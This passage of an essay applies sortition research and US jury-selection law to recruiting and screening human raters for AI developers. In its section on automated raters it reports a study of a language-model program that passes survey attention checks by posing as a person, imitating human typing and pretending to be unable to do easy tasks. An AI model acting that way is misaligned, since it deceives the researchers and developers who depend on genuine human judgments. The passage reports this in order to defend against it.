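The 0.75 chance gives volunteers a reason to pose as female non-graduates. A female graduate only has to leave her degree off the form. If she does, three people appear to be female non-graduates, and LEXIMIN still gives that group 1.5 seats on average, so her chance is 0.5. This is less than 0.75 because she has enlarged the group, but it is twice her chance if she tells the truth. A male graduate's chance would remain 0.25 if he hid his degree.

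The reward can be much larger. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) describes a pool with the same structure but only one member in the scarcest group. In a version of the example with 100 volunteers and ten seats, the quotas split the panel evenly on two characteristics, A and B. Of the volunteers, 25 have both, 25 have neither, 49 have only A and one has only B. Each valid panel must include as many people with only A as with only B. LEXIMIN guarantees the lone volunteer a seat because that is the only way to raise the chances of the 49 with only A to about 2 percent each.

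Someone who guesses which combination is scarce can therefore claim it and be sure of selection. Baharav and Flanigan report that this can also happen with real pools. It happens because LEXIMIN raises the lowest chances of selection regardless of how high the highest become.

A rule called Minimax does the reverse and makes the highest chance as low as possible. It gives the best protection against lying, but it often leaves many volunteers with no chance at all. Baharav and Flanigan propose a compromise, Goldilocks, which picks the lottery with the lowest value of

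highest chance / average chance + average chance / lowest chance

In the twelve-person pool, the average chance of being selected is one third. For x between 1 and 1.5, the formula becomes 3x/2 + 2/x, which is lowest when x is about 1.15. Female non-graduates then have a chance of 0.58 and male graduates 0.19. A female graduate has a chance of 0.42 if she is honest and 0.50 if she hides her degree, so lying gains her much less than under LEXIMIN.

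In most cases drawn from real assembly data, Goldilocks kept the lowest chance of selection nearly as high as LEXIMIN did and the highest nearly as low as Minimax did. Baharav and Flanigan also prove that volunteers gain less from lying as the pool grows, as long as every combination of characteristics in it has plenty of members. A developer could therefore reduce the temptation to lie by inviting more people.

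Raters may have more reason to lie than assembly members if the work is well paid and lasts for months. A developer could check ages and addresses against documents, but would find it hard to prove that someone has concealed a degree, and no document shows whether a person distrusts AI. Goldilocks therefore looks like a better choice than LEXIMIN when many quotas depend on answers that nobody can check.

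### Who serves with whom

Volunteers' individual chances of selection do not determine which of them serve together. The developer could also produce LEXIMIN's chances of 0.25 and 0.75 by choosing two male graduates and two female non-graduates three-quarters of the time, and two female graduates and two male non-graduates the rest of the time. No panel would then include all four groups.

de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, note that the existing programs leave such choices to technical details. The lotteries they produce use only a few of the possible panels, so some volunteers may nearly always serve together and others never. The researchers instead maximize entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is:

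entropy = −Σ p × log(p), summed over all valid panels, where p is a panel's probability

If quotas are the only constraint, entropy is highest when all valid panels are equally likely. One way to achieve this is to draw k volunteers at random and redraw until a group meets the quotas. This would take about eight draws on average in the twelve-person pool, but far too many in a real one. The researchers' program instead counts the valid panels and uses the counts to draw one directly. It worked for 78 of the 86 real selection problems they tried and failed only on problems with unusually many quotas.

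The next table compares the rules on the twelve-person pool. The last column shows a female graduate's chance of being selected if she claims not to have a degree.

| Rule | Male graduate | Female graduate or male non-graduate | Female non-graduate | Female graduate who lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEGACY | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| LEXIMIN | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Minimax | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
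| Goldilocks | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

On real data too, maximum entropy was fairer to individuals than LEGACY but less fair than rules such as LEXIMIN. Its advantage is that its panels tended to contain a wider mix of combinations of characteristics. To test what happens to characteristics that the organizers did not think of, de Azevedo and Gölz removed one set of quotas, such as those for age, and checked how often the panels met them anyway. Maximum-entropy panels met the missing quotas more often than panels from the existing programs, which never met them for a fair share of characteristics.

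A second version of the method starts from a fixed chance of selection for each volunteer and makes the lottery as random as those chances allow. A developer could set the chances with Goldilocks and then use this method to choose who serves together.

### Replacing people who drop out

Months can pass between the selection of a citizens' assembly and its first meeting, and some members never turn up. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) examined dropouts from 22 Canadian and three US assemblies. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out at higher rates. A panel that meets every quota on the day of the lottery can therefore become unbalanced before it starts work.

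Organizers choose alternates in advance because by the time a member fails to appear, it is too late to recruit a replacement. Some select a complete second panel, while others add extra people from groups in which they expect dropouts. Assos and colleagues instead use data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out. Their program simulates many possible sets of dropouts and picks the alternates who, on average, would best restore the quotas.

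Suppose a panel of four has one member from each combination of sex and education. Non-graduates drop out 20 percent of the time and graduates 5 percent, independently. If one member drops out, only someone of the same sex and education can restore the balance. A female non-graduate alternate would restore it about 14 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a female graduate. Even rough estimates of who is likely to drop out can therefore help organizers choose a much more useful alternate.

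In tests on real assemblies, the method gave better representation than the usual rules of thumb and needed fewer alternates. It assumes that people drop out independently, which is reasonable when strangers leave for personal reasons such as a sick child or a broken-down car. The assumption is less safe for raters, because a pay cut or a run of disturbing prompts could make many of them quit at once.

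A developer can replace panel members more easily because online raters do not all have to start at the same time. When someone leaves, the developer can draw a replacement with similar characteristics from the remaining volunteers. It still needs to track who leaves, since a panel could lose most of its non-graduates after a few weeks while the developer continues to describe it as balanced.

### Combinations that quotas miss

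Quotas for women and for young people do not guarantee that a panel will include any young women. In the twelve-person example, a panel of two male graduates and two female non-graduates meets every quota but includes no female graduates.

Setting a quota for each combination of traits soon becomes impossible. According to Procaccia's slides, Climate Assembly UK used three categories for gender, four for age, twelve for region, three for education, two for ethnicity, two for urban or rural residence, and four for concern about climate change. These categories allow 6,912 combinations, but the panel had only 110 seats.

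Flanigan and colleagues compared one UK pool with a national survey to see how well LEGACY and LEXIMIN represented pairs of characteristics. Both were fairly accurate for most pairs, but both were off by more than 15 percentage points for a few. Characteristics tended to combine in the panels as if they were unrelated. Suppose half the public is over 50 and 40 percent has a degree, but only 30 percent of those over 50 do. Older graduates then make up 15 percent of the public, but a panel with separate quotas for age and education would tend towards 20 percent (half of 40 percent).

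A developer that knows which combinations of characteristics matter can add quotas for a few of them. It can also tell the program to keep each combination's expected share of the panel close to its share of the population, without making this a strict requirement. Both options need reliable population figures, which rarely exist for combinations of more than two or three characteristics.

Ebadian and Micha (2024), in *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation*, avoid listing groups in advance. They measure how different any two people are across all the recorded characteristics, and treat a person as well represented if some panel members are close to them. Any group is entitled to seats in proportion to its size, whatever its members have in common. Formally, a panel is in the "core" if

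no group of s people out of n could choose a panel of at most (s/n) × k members that would represent all of them better

To choose k panelists from n volunteers, the method grows a circle around each volunteer, with distance measuring how different two people are. When a circle contains n/k people, it gets a seat, and the process continues with the people not yet covered. A lottery then picks a panel with at least one member from every circle, while giving each volunteer the same chance, k/n, of being chosen. The result is only approximately in the core, meaning that no group could use its proportional share of seats to bring every member's representatives more than six times closer. No rule that gives everyone an equal chance can guarantee a factor below two.

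A young, rural graduate might then have someone similar on the panel, even though no quota mentions that combination. But someone has to decide how to measure the distance between two people, for example whether a twenty-year age gap counts for more than a difference in religion. If the developer decides, it regains some of the influence the lottery was supposed to remove.

The method also assumes that the organizers can draw anyone in the population. If a developer applied it directly to the twelve volunteers, the six male graduates would be entitled to two of the four seats because they are half the pool, even if they are a much smaller share of the public. The developer would need to adjust for who volunteers, or keep some quotas.

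### Opinions that quotas miss

Volunteers may also differ from people who refuse in ways that no form records. Suppose half the public trusts AI companies and, in every demographic group, people who trust them are three times as likely to volunteer. The pool will then be 75 percent trusting. A panel balanced by age, sex, education and region will also be about 75 percent trusting, because trusting people are overrepresented among the volunteers from every group.

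If a developer suspects that trust in AI companies affects who volunteers, it can ask volunteers how much they trust those companies and set a quota to match a survey of the public. Climate Assembly UK did something similar when it recorded volunteers' concern about climate change. This works for opinions that somebody has thought to measure, if people answer honestly and the survey is not skewed by the same kind of refusal to take part.

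Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, try to correct for volunteering more directly. If q is a person's chance of joining the pool when invited, then their chance of moving from the pool to the panel should be

selection probability = k × (1/q) / (sum of 1/q over the whole pool)

If 2 percent of one group and 6 percent of another accept the invitation, a volunteer from the first group would be three times as likely to get a seat as a volunteer from the second. This cancels out the difference in response rates, so everyone in the population has nearly the same overall chance of serving, and every combination of characteristics gets close to its proportional share of seats on average.

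Nobody observes q, so the researchers estimate it by comparing the characteristics of volunteers with those of people in a general survey. If trust in AI companies appears in neither source, trusting and distrustful people who are otherwise similar will get the same estimate, and the panel will keep its bias. An error in the estimate can also make someone's chance of selection far too high or too low in a way that is hard to explain to them. Quotas are cruder, but anyone can check whether a panel meets them.

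### Why American juries have no quotas

American courts leave the balance of each jury to chance. They have less need to correct for volunteering because they can compel people to serve, but that can't fully explain the practice, since jury pools such as Harris County's are far from proportional to the population.

The law is a greater obstacle. If a court capped the number of men on a jury at six, for example, it would have to turn the next man away because of his sex, which federal law forbids. In *United States v. Ovalle* (1998), a Michigan district had removed some non-Black people from its jury wheel to bring the wheel's racial makeup closer to the population's. A federal appeals court held that this unlawfully excluded people because of their race.

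Quotas also fit poorly with a juror's role. A juror has to judge the evidence impartially, and seating someone as a Hispanic woman or a young man could suggest that they are there to speak for that group. Assembly members can legitimately bring their group's concerns to policy discussions. A rater panel that tells a developer what the public thinks is closer to an assembly, so the case for quotas is stronger for such a panel than for a jury.

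Developers who choose raters by race or sex can break discrimination law if the raters are employees or contractors. OpenAI said it faced this legal obstacle when hiring for InstructGPT. Quotas for education, region or attitudes to AI would probably carry less legal risk. A quota for education would also address the shortage of raters without degrees.

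## Removing people for a stated reason

A balanced panel can still include people who cannot do the work or who have a stake in the result. In court, one side can challenge such a person for cause, and a judge decides whether to remove them. A developer that screens its own raters plays both roles. Even well-founded removals can skew the panel, because the people removed may think differently from those who stay.

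### Who asks and who decides

Challenges for cause matter especially in Arizona, which McMurdie and colleagues describe as the first state to eliminate peremptory challenges. *Rule 18.5. Procedure for Jury Selection* (2022) sets out the state's procedure for criminal trials. A lawyer challenges a juror on the record but out of the jurors' hearing, and has to show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the juror cannot give a fair and impartial verdict. The judge must weigh all of the juror's answers and conduct before deciding.

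Ohio's Supreme Court also requires judges to consider all of a prospective juror's answers, according to Court News Ohio's *Judge Made No Error When Refusing to Disqualify Jury Pool Members* (2026). The court upheld a judge's refusal to remove four people whom a lawyer had challenged over some of their answers.

Judges can also remove people too readily. The Arizona Supreme Court (2024) found that a trial court had not asked one juror enough questions to conclude objectively that they could not be fair. Under the standard the Supreme Court applied, a juror's views justify removal only if they would "prevent or substantially impair" the juror in following the judge's instructions.

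Judges have often tried to "rehabilitate" jurors who admit to doubts by getting them to say that they can set their opinions aside. An official comment added to Arizona's rule in 2022 advises judges not to do this with leading questions. It recommends open-ended questions that let jurors explain their views.

The advice is hard to apply. In the sexual assault trial reviewed in *State v. Puga* (Arizona Court of Appeals, 2025), a prospective juror said that a caregiver had exposed himself to her when she was nine, and that she didn't know how this would affect her. The judge reminded her that jurors may consider only the evidence, and asked whether she could set the experience aside. "I think I might, yeah," she replied. The judge told her that "mights and maybes are difficult for us", and she then said she felt pretty confident. She joined the jury, which convicted the defendant.

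Two of the three appeal judges thought the trial judge had only clarified an unclear answer. The third thought the judge had let her know which answer the court needed, and would have ordered a new trial. He also pointed out that the court had started with just 29 prospective jurors, with a snowstorm on the way, and that the judge and a prosecutor had both said they were worried about running out. A developer that is short of raters will feel similar pressure to accept a doubtful assurance.

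All three judges agreed that another juror could serve, even though she had been sexually assaulted twenty years earlier. Her experience was not enough to prove that she would be unfair.

The law on rehabilitation may still change. In May 2026 the Arizona Supreme Court agreed to review *Jamie Clem v Pinal County/Teeple*. The issue is whether a judge in a civil case may rehabilitate a challenged juror solely by asking whether they can be fair. The court heard argument on June 23, according to its *Agendas and Cases Before the Court*.

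### How well questioning detects bias

Some courts ask prospective jurors little more than their occupation, family situation and previous jury service. *The Impact of Minimal Versus Extended Voir Dire* (Salerno et al., 2021) compared these questions with longer questionnaires about relevant attitudes, using mock cases that included medical malpractice and an insurer's bad faith. The attitude questions better predicted how mock jurors would decide, and rehabilitation by a judge did not remove the attitudes' influence.

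The study helped persuade Arizona's Statewide Jury Selection Workgroup, whose *Report and Recommendations* (2021) led to the current rule. The group recommended written questionnaires of fewer than 60 questions, some open and some closed. People are often uncomfortable discussing drug use, mental health or a crime against them in open court, and the workgroup reports that they answer more fully and candidly in writing.

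Jurors may also hide their opinions because they want to seem responsible. *The Ubiquitous Practice of Prehabilitation Leads Prospective Jurors to Conceal Their Biases* (2014), a trial consultant's article in The Jury Expert, argues that the courtroom itself pushes people towards the "right" answers. Raters have a stronger motive to hide their opinions, since a frank answer could cost them paid work.

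When few people are biased, even a good question wrongly flags many fair people. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are biased, and a question flags 60 percent of them but also 10 percent of the others. It flags 60 biased people and 90 fair ones, so a flagged person has only a 40 percent chance of being biased, which would not meet Arizona's standard. If those 150 people then answer a second, equally accurate question whose errors are independent of the first question's, it flags 36 biased people and 9 fair ones. A person flagged twice has an 80 percent chance of being biased, which would justify removal, but 64 of the 100 biased people would remain.

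Rehabilitation could make up for some of these errors if it helped people set their biases aside. Crocker and Kovera (2010) tested this in *The Effects of Rehabilitative Voir Dire on Juror Bias and Decision Making*, using a case with an insanity defense. Biased and unbiased mock jurors went through either standard questioning or rehabilitation by a judge, then watched a video of the trial. Rehabilitation changed their attitudes to the insanity defense and made them less inclined to find the defendant guilty.

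However, rehabilitation affected biased and unbiased jurors alike. Suppose biased jurors would average 8 on a ten-point scale of guilt and unbiased jurors 6. If rehabilitation lowers both averages by one point, both groups become more lenient but remain two points apart. In a second experiment, watching a rehabilitation did not affect people's impressions of the judge's personal beliefs. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that the jurors were influenced by their guesses about what the judge thought of the case.

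Judges may also be too easily reassured. In another experiment, small changes in the confidence jurors expressed in their own fairness affected judges' decisions about bias, but not those of lawyers or lay people. A developer should therefore give little weight to a rater's promise to be objective.

### Death-qualified juries

Removing people for a reason that is true of them can still change the jury. In death penalty cases, American courts remove people whose opposition to execution would keep them from following the law, as well as people who would impose a death sentence automatically. Lawyers call this death qualification. The same jury normally decides guilt before it considers the sentence, so death qualification also excludes people who could have judged guilt fairly.

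*Due Process vs. Crime Control* (Fitzgerald and Ellsworth, 1984) analyzed a survey of 811 people eligible for jury service in Alameda County, California. About 17 percent of those who could judge guilt fairly would have failed death qualification. The figure was 25.5 percent among Black respondents and 16.5 percent among white respondents, and it was higher for women than for men.

Cowan, Thompson and Ellsworth (1984), in *The Effects of Death Qualification on Jurors' Predisposition to Convict and on the Quality of Deliberation*, showed 288 people a two-and-a-half-hour recording of a homicide trial. Before any discussion, 78 percent of those who would pass death qualification voted guilty, compared with 53 percent of those who would fail it. The second group had only 30 people, so the true difference could be quite a bit smaller or larger.

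If 17 percent of the pool would fail death qualification, these figures imply that an ordinary jury of twelve would start with an average of about 3.2 votes for acquittal, compared with about 2.7 for a death-qualified jury. That loss of about half a vote affects defendants in every capital trial. The participants also deliberated in groups, and those whose groups included people who would fail death qualification remembered the evidence better.

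The Supreme Court considered this research in *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986). An Arkansas judge had removed eight prospective jurors who said they could never vote for the death penalty, and the jury convicted Ardia McCree of murder but sentenced him to life in prison. The Court doubted the studies, partly because the participants were not real jurors deciding a defendant's fate. It then assumed for the sake of argument that death qualification makes juries somewhat more likely to convict, but still upheld the practice.

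The Court reasoned that the fair cross-section requirement applies only to the jury pool, and that people who share an attitude that would stop them from doing a juror's duty are not a distinctive group. McCree also argued that a jury is not impartial if the court has removed one side of a debate. The Court replied that impartiality depends on whether each juror will apply the law to the facts, not on the jury's mix of opinions, and that the same twelve people could have been chosen by chance. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, objecting that death qualification gives the prosecution an advantage it has in no other kind of case.

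The majority's reply works less well for a rater panel that is meant to show what the public thinks, because the developer wants to measure the mix of opinions. Removing someone can make that measurement less accurate even when the removal is fair to that person.

### Grounds for removing a rater

Some states list their grounds for removal in law. The UNC School of Government's *Jury Selection* (2018), a guide for lawyers in North Carolina, includes among that state's grounds a close family relationship to the defendant or alleged victim, an existing opinion about the defendant's guilt, and an inability "as a matter of conscience" to reach a verdict in accordance with the law. The rule about family carries over easily to raters, who should not judge their own employer's chatbot, but the rule about existing opinions does not, at least when the developer wants to know what people prefer.

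The table suggests what should count as enough evidence against a rater on each of five grounds.

| Ground | Enough for removal | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Inability to do the task | Fails a reading test based on the real work, after a second attempt | Has no degree, or writes informally |
| Conflict of interest | Works for the developer or a competitor, or is suing one of them | Dislikes AI companies, or prefers another chatbot |
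| Refusal to follow instructions | Keeps ignoring a rule in practice comparisons after someone has explained it | Thinks the rule is wrong |
| Inattention | Often reverses their own choices when the better answer is obvious | Works fast, or disagrees with other raters |
| Automated participation | Cannot confirm their identity, or admits that a model made the choices | A program flags their writing as AI-generated |

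A developer can give a rater twenty practice comparisons and look at the results, but a judge cannot try a juror out on a practice trial. Developers can therefore rely much less than courts on what people say about themselves.

### Raters who don't pay attention

Surveys often test attention with an instruction hidden in a question, such as "choose 'strongly disagree' for this item". For preference comparisons, a better method is to show some pairs of answers twice, in swapped positions, and check whether the rater prefers the same answer both times. This compares each rater's choices only with their own, so it doesn't penalize unusual opinions.

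Suppose the developer repeats 20 pairs and removes anyone who is consistent on fewer than 15. Someone who clicks at random has about a 2 percent chance of passing, and someone who always picks the answer on the left has no chance. A careful rater who is consistent 85 percent of the time has a 93 percent chance. But if the answers are so similar that the same rater is consistent only 70 percent of the time, the chance of passing falls to 42 percent. The developer should therefore use pairs with an obvious difference, such as pairs where one answer is off topic.

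### Automated raters

Attention checks no longer show that a participant is human. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that uses a language model to fill in online surveys. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 standard attention checks. It could answer as a person of a given age and education, imitate human mouse movements and typing mistakes, and pretend to be unable to do tasks that are easy for a model but hard for most people.

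Such checks can even increase the share of programs in the pool. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are programs that pass 99.8 percent of the time, and 5 percent of the human applicants fail through carelessness. The check will remove 45 people and almost no programs, raising the programs' share from 10 percent to about 10.5 percent.

Real people can also hand the work to a chatbot. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that 33 to 46 percent of the Mechanical Turk workers in their study used a language model for a summarizing task. A preference comparison leaves even less evidence of chatbot use, because the rater only has to click. If many raters did this, the developer would be training its model on another model's preferences while believing it had consulted the public.

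Software meant to detect AI-generated text is a poor basis for removing raters. *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven such programs on essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam, and on average the programs wrongly flagged 61 percent of the essays. Detectors have changed since then, but a developer that relied on one without checking it could remove many of its immigrant raters.

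Programs are probably easier to keep out at recruitment. A developer that mails invitations to randomly drawn home addresses can put a single-use code in each letter, so nobody can invent large numbers of extra participants. It can then confirm each person's identity on a video call and supervise some of the rating. People may be less frank if a technology company knows their name, so an outside survey organization should hold the identities and pass on only code numbers. These measures would not stop a real rater from consulting a chatbot at home, but the developer could check whether that person's choices change in supervised sessions, where they have to choose without help.

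### Raters who object

The hardest cases involve people who could do the work but refuse part of it, such as raters who don't want to read descriptions of child abuse. Letting them skip this material is humane, but they may also be the people who most want the chatbot to refuse to write it.

Suppose 20 percent of a panel decline to read a violent story, and 90 percent of them would have preferred the chatbot to refuse the request. Of the other raters, 50 percent prefer a refusal. The full panel would have favored refusing by 58 percent to 42, but the remaining raters are evenly split. As with death qualification, the removals change the result even though each person left for a good reason.

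Removing these people from the panel altogether would make this worse, since the developer would lose their opinions on everything else too. Courts can send a juror who is unsuitable for one trial to a different one, and a developer can similarly give a rater different prompts. It can also describe the disturbing material in a sentence and ask whether the chatbot should produce it, so that no one has to read it. The developer should count the people who decline even that, because if they make up 20 percent of the panel, its result could be badly off.

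Other raters reject the guidelines themselves. A rater might, for example, consider it cowardly that the chatbot must never take a position on abortion. Under the standard in *Lockhart*, someone who believes the death penalty is unjust may still serve as a juror if they are willing to put the law first. By the same standard, a developer would keep any rater who applies the rule on practice comparisons, whatever they think of it. This avoids the weakness of rehabilitation, because the developer doesn't have to take the rater's word that they will follow the rule.

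Whether to remove a rater who won't apply the rule depends on what the panel is for. A developer that wants raters to extend its own judgment can reasonably remove those who refuse, just as a court removes jurors who will not follow the law. But if the panel is supposed to have authority over how the chatbot discusses abortion, the developer has already decided the question by writing the rule, and removing the objectors would leave only people willing to accept its answer. The developer also can't say, as a court can, that the rule came from an elected legislature, so it should let such a panel reject the rule and record how many members do.

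### A screening protocol

Written grounds for removal do little good if the side that loses a challenge can look for other reasons. *MCAO secretly investigated jurors with detectives and confidential FBI database*, a report by the Phoenix television station ABC15, describes a death penalty case in which this happened. In September 2025, prosecutors asked a judge to remove two jurors because of their "demeanor" and "body language". The judge refused. The prosecutors then had detectives investigate both jurors and search for them in an FBI database, without telling the court or the defense. For one juror, the search turned up a case in which she had been a victim and a dismissed case about shoplifting formula for her baby. She later left the jury.

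*Major changes after ABC15 exposes secret juror investigations* (Biscobing, 2026) reports that ABC15's story has changed how Arizona's legal system handles jurors' privacy, although experts think important problems remain. An AI developer may know far more about its raters than the prosecutors knew about the jurors they investigated, particularly if the raters use its chatbot. The developer should have to screen raters without using that information.

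A protocol for rater panels could borrow the courts' division of roles as follows:

1. Before recruiting anyone, the developer publishes its grounds for removal and the evidence that each one requires.
2. Prospective raters answer written, mostly open-ended questions about those grounds only, and complete practice comparisons. The developer tells them who will see their answers.
3. Anyone who wants a rater removed, including the developer's staff, submits the reason and evidence in writing. The rater sees both and can reply.
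4. A reviewer who has no use for the data, such as someone at a university or survey organization, decides whether the ground more likely than not applies. The reviewer doesn't see whether the rater tends to agree with the developer, and receives the same fee whatever the decision.
5. The reviewer records the ground, the evidence and the decision, along with the rater's demographic details. The rater's earlier comparisons stay on file so that others can check what difference the removal made.
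6. The developer replaces the rater with someone similar from the pool, and publishes how many people each ground removed from each group.

Arizona's appeal judges had to defer to the trial judge because they could not see the juror's face or hear her voice. In this protocol, nearly all the evidence would be in writing, so a second reviewer could examine what the first one saw.

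## Removing people without a stated reason

A lawyer who suspects that a prospective juror is biased but cannot prove it may use one of a limited number of peremptory challenges, which need no stated reason. AI developers do something similar with agreement filters, which drop raters whose answers differ too often from the developer's or from other raters'. But developers can drop any number of raters this way, and no opposing side can remove raters too.

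### Why courts allow peremptory challenges

Few people want to tell a judge that they would be unfair, but a peremptory challenge lets a lawyer remove a potential juror for an evasive answer or a hostile look. According to *Arizona Eliminates Peremptory Challenges* (Arizona State Law Journal, 2022), supporters also value these challenges as a last resort when a judge has wrongly refused to remove someone for cause.

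Because both sides have peremptory challenges, the final jury should include few people whom either side strongly distrusts. The median US state allows each side six challenges in a felony trial without the death penalty, according to *The Effect of Jury Selection on Convictions by Race* (Halper and Kashner, 2024). The limit encourages lawyers to save their challenges for the jurors who worry them most.

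The freedom to act on a hunch also makes it easy to discriminate. McMurdie and colleagues write that prosecutors gained their full power to strike jurors after the Civil War, when Black Americans could serve on juries, at least in theory. They cite a study of death penalty trials in North Carolina, where prosecutors struck 52.6 percent of eligible Black people in the jury pool and 25.7 percent of everyone else.

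### Batson's three steps

In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may not strike jurors because of their race. It later extended the rule to sex and to strikes by any party. A judge deals with an objection in three steps:

1. The objecting party points to facts that suggest discrimination, such as strikes that fall mostly on Black people.
2. The party that made the strikes gives a neutral reason for each one.
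3. The objecting party can argue that these reasons are a pretext, and the judge decides whether they are the real ones.

The usual evidence at the third step is a comparison with jurors who stayed. If a prosecutor says he struck a Black woman because her brother has a conviction, but kept a white woman whose brother also has one, he probably had another reason.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Pitchford v. Cain* (2026) shows how a judge can skip this step. In 2004, Terry Pitchford, then 18, and another teenager robbed a grocery store in Mississippi, and the owner died of gunshot wounds. At Pitchford's trial, the prosecutor struck four of the five Black prospective jurors. He said that one had come back to court 15 minutes late, two had brothers convicted of violent offenses, and the fourth was, like Pitchford, a young, unmarried father.

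The judge called each reason neutral and moved on to the defense's strikes. When Pitchford's lawyers raised their objection again at the end of jury selection, the judge said it was already clear in the record and that there was no violation. The judge never decided whether the prosecutor's reasons were the real ones. In a county that was about 40 percent Black, a jury of eleven white people and one Black person convicted Pitchford and sentenced him to death.

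Mississippi's highest court held that Pitchford, by not raising it at trial, had given up the argument that the reasons for the strikes were pretexts. In May 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this holding was unreasonable because the trial judge had not given Pitchford's lawyers a proper chance to make the argument. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, replied that the lawyers had only offered statistics and had never compared the struck jurors with white ones. One of the lawyers had later said that she failed to challenge the reasons as pretextual. The majority did not decide whether the strikes were discriminatory, leaving that question open more than twenty years after the robbery.

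The third step is difficult even for a judge who takes it seriously, because the judge must determine what a lawyer was thinking. In another case, *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), Justice Stephen Breyer counted 23 judges involved over 17 years, of whom six had found a violation and sixteen had not. McMurdie and colleagues report that Arizona's appeal courts found an error in only 4.4 percent of the *Batson* claims they decided. Some of the failed claims were presumably unfounded, but a test that almost any neutral reason can satisfy will also miss some real discrimination.

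### Reform or abolition

Washington and California kept peremptory challenges but made it easier to object to them, while Arizona abolished them.

| System | What the judge must decide | Reasons the rules treat as suspect |
|---|---|---|
| *Batson* | Did the lawyer strike this person because of race or sex? | None listed |
| Washington, from 2018 | Could an objective observer view race or ethnicity as a factor? | Several, including distrust of the police and past contact with them |
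| California, criminal trials from 2022 | Is it substantially likely that a reasonable person would view race, sex, religion or another protected trait as a factor? | A longer list |
| Arizona, from 2022 | Can this person be fair? (Challenges for cause only) | Not applicable |

Washington doesn't require anyone to prove what the lawyer intended. A lawyer who cites a juror's body language or attitude as a reason for removal must also notify the court and the other side, and someone must corroborate the behavior. California's courts are also wary of such reasons. *Calif. Supreme Court Reverses Strike Of 'Less Attentive' Juror* (Clough, 2026) reports a ruling that a prosecutor could not strike someone merely for seeming less attentive than others.

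Critics of Washington's rule objected that an observer "could" view race as a factor in almost any strike. Others expect lawyers to find new reasons that are not on the list. Still, the rule has had some effect. McMurdie and colleagues cite a count showing that Washington's appeal courts reversed one case over a peremptory challenge between 1995 and 2017, and at least eight since the rule took effect.

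A neutral reason can also exclude one group more than others even when it isn't a pretext. *Mich. Justices To Hear Challenge To Juror Strike Rule* (Lowrey, 2026) describes a Michigan court rule used to strike people who have been charged with a crime. A defendant argues that the rule lets prosecutors exclude Black people, who are disproportionately arrested, and the state's highest court has agreed to hear the case.

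### What happened in Arizona

McMurdie and colleagues compared juries in Maricopa County, where most Arizonans live, in 2019 and 2022. They measured each group's loss rate, which is its share of the venire minus its share of the final jury. The loss rate for non-white people fell by about a third in criminal cases and a sixth in civil cases. For Hispanic people, it fell sharply in criminal cases but rose in civil ones.

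These changes are small in absolute terms. In 2019, white people made up 76.6 percent of criminal venires and 80 percent of criminal juries, so the non-white share fell by 3.4 percentage points between venire and jury. Reducing that gap by one third would shrink it by about one point, or add one non-white juror per hundred seats.

Opponents had predicted more deadlocked juries and slower trials, but the county's figures show little sign of either.

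| Maricopa County | Before abolition | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal trials with a hung jury | 27 of 409 | 13 of 195 |
| Criminal mistrials | 23 of 451 | 3 of 195 |
| Charges before a jury that ended in conviction | 82% | 79% |
| Average time to select a jury | 0.72 days | 0.78 days |
| Prospective jurors needed per juror seated | 4.3 | 3.1 |

The comparison cannot show that abolition caused the changes in who served, because it has no control county and Arizona introduced longer questionnaires and better juror pay in the same year. The pandemic may also have affected who turned up. Judge McMurdie had co-written the petition that led to abolition, so independent research would be more persuasive.

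Halper and Kashner provide some, using New Mexico as a control because it still has peremptory challenges. They define the conviction gap as the conviction rate of Hispanic defendants minus that of non-Hispanic defendants charged with the same crimes, and then calculate

effect = (change in Maricopa County's gap after 2021) − (change in New Mexico's gap after 2021)

In Maricopa County, Hispanic defendants went from about 8 percentage points more likely to be convicted to about 6 points less likely, while the gap in New Mexico barely changed. The estimated effect is a fall of 13 to 17 points, depending on the method.

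This design is stronger because anything that affected both places equally, such as a regional change in attitudes, cancels out. The researchers also found no clear change in how often Hispanic defendants went to trial, which makes it less likely that the gap fell because their cases had become stronger. The gap fell most in the courtrooms where it had been largest, as one would expect if some prosecutors there had been using strikes to exclude jurors sympathetic to Hispanic defendants.

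Still, the result is uncertain. Given the standard error, the true fall could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 23 points. Halper and Kashner inferred ethnicity from surnames and had no information about the jurors. Their control also cannot separate the effect of abolition from the effects of Arizona's other jury reforms, including the advice to judges to stop rehabilitating jurors. The gap reversed instead of closing, so it is hard to say whether the new juries are fairer or just different.

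An older study that Halper and Kashner cite found that prosecution and defense strikes largely cancel out in their effect on a jury's racial makeup. Maricopa County's 2019 figures fit this finding. Prosecutors struck Black people at a rate 40 percent above their share of the venire, and defense lawyers struck them at a rate at least 57 percent below it. If both sides made the same number of strikes, Black people received about 9 percent fewer strikes than would match their share. Removals for cause and hardship may therefore explain much of why the county's juries were whiter than its venires.

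The large change in verdicts could still be consistent with this. Lawyers also strike people for their jobs, opinions and manner, so two juries with the same racial mix can judge a case differently.

Arizona's lawyers and judges disagree about the abolition of peremptory challenges. Fradella, Spohn and colleagues (2025) surveyed 195 people who work in the state's legal system for *Justice system actors’ perceptions of the elimination of peremptory challenges in Arizona*. Judges tended to support the change because they thought it more efficient, while trial lawyers regretted losing control over selection and thought trials had become less fair. Defendants had the most to lose from the change, but *Evaluating the Elimination of Peremptory Challenges in Arizona*, which draws on interviews with public defenders, concludes that abolition is workable, partly because lawyers can now question jurors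 more fully.

### Agreement filters

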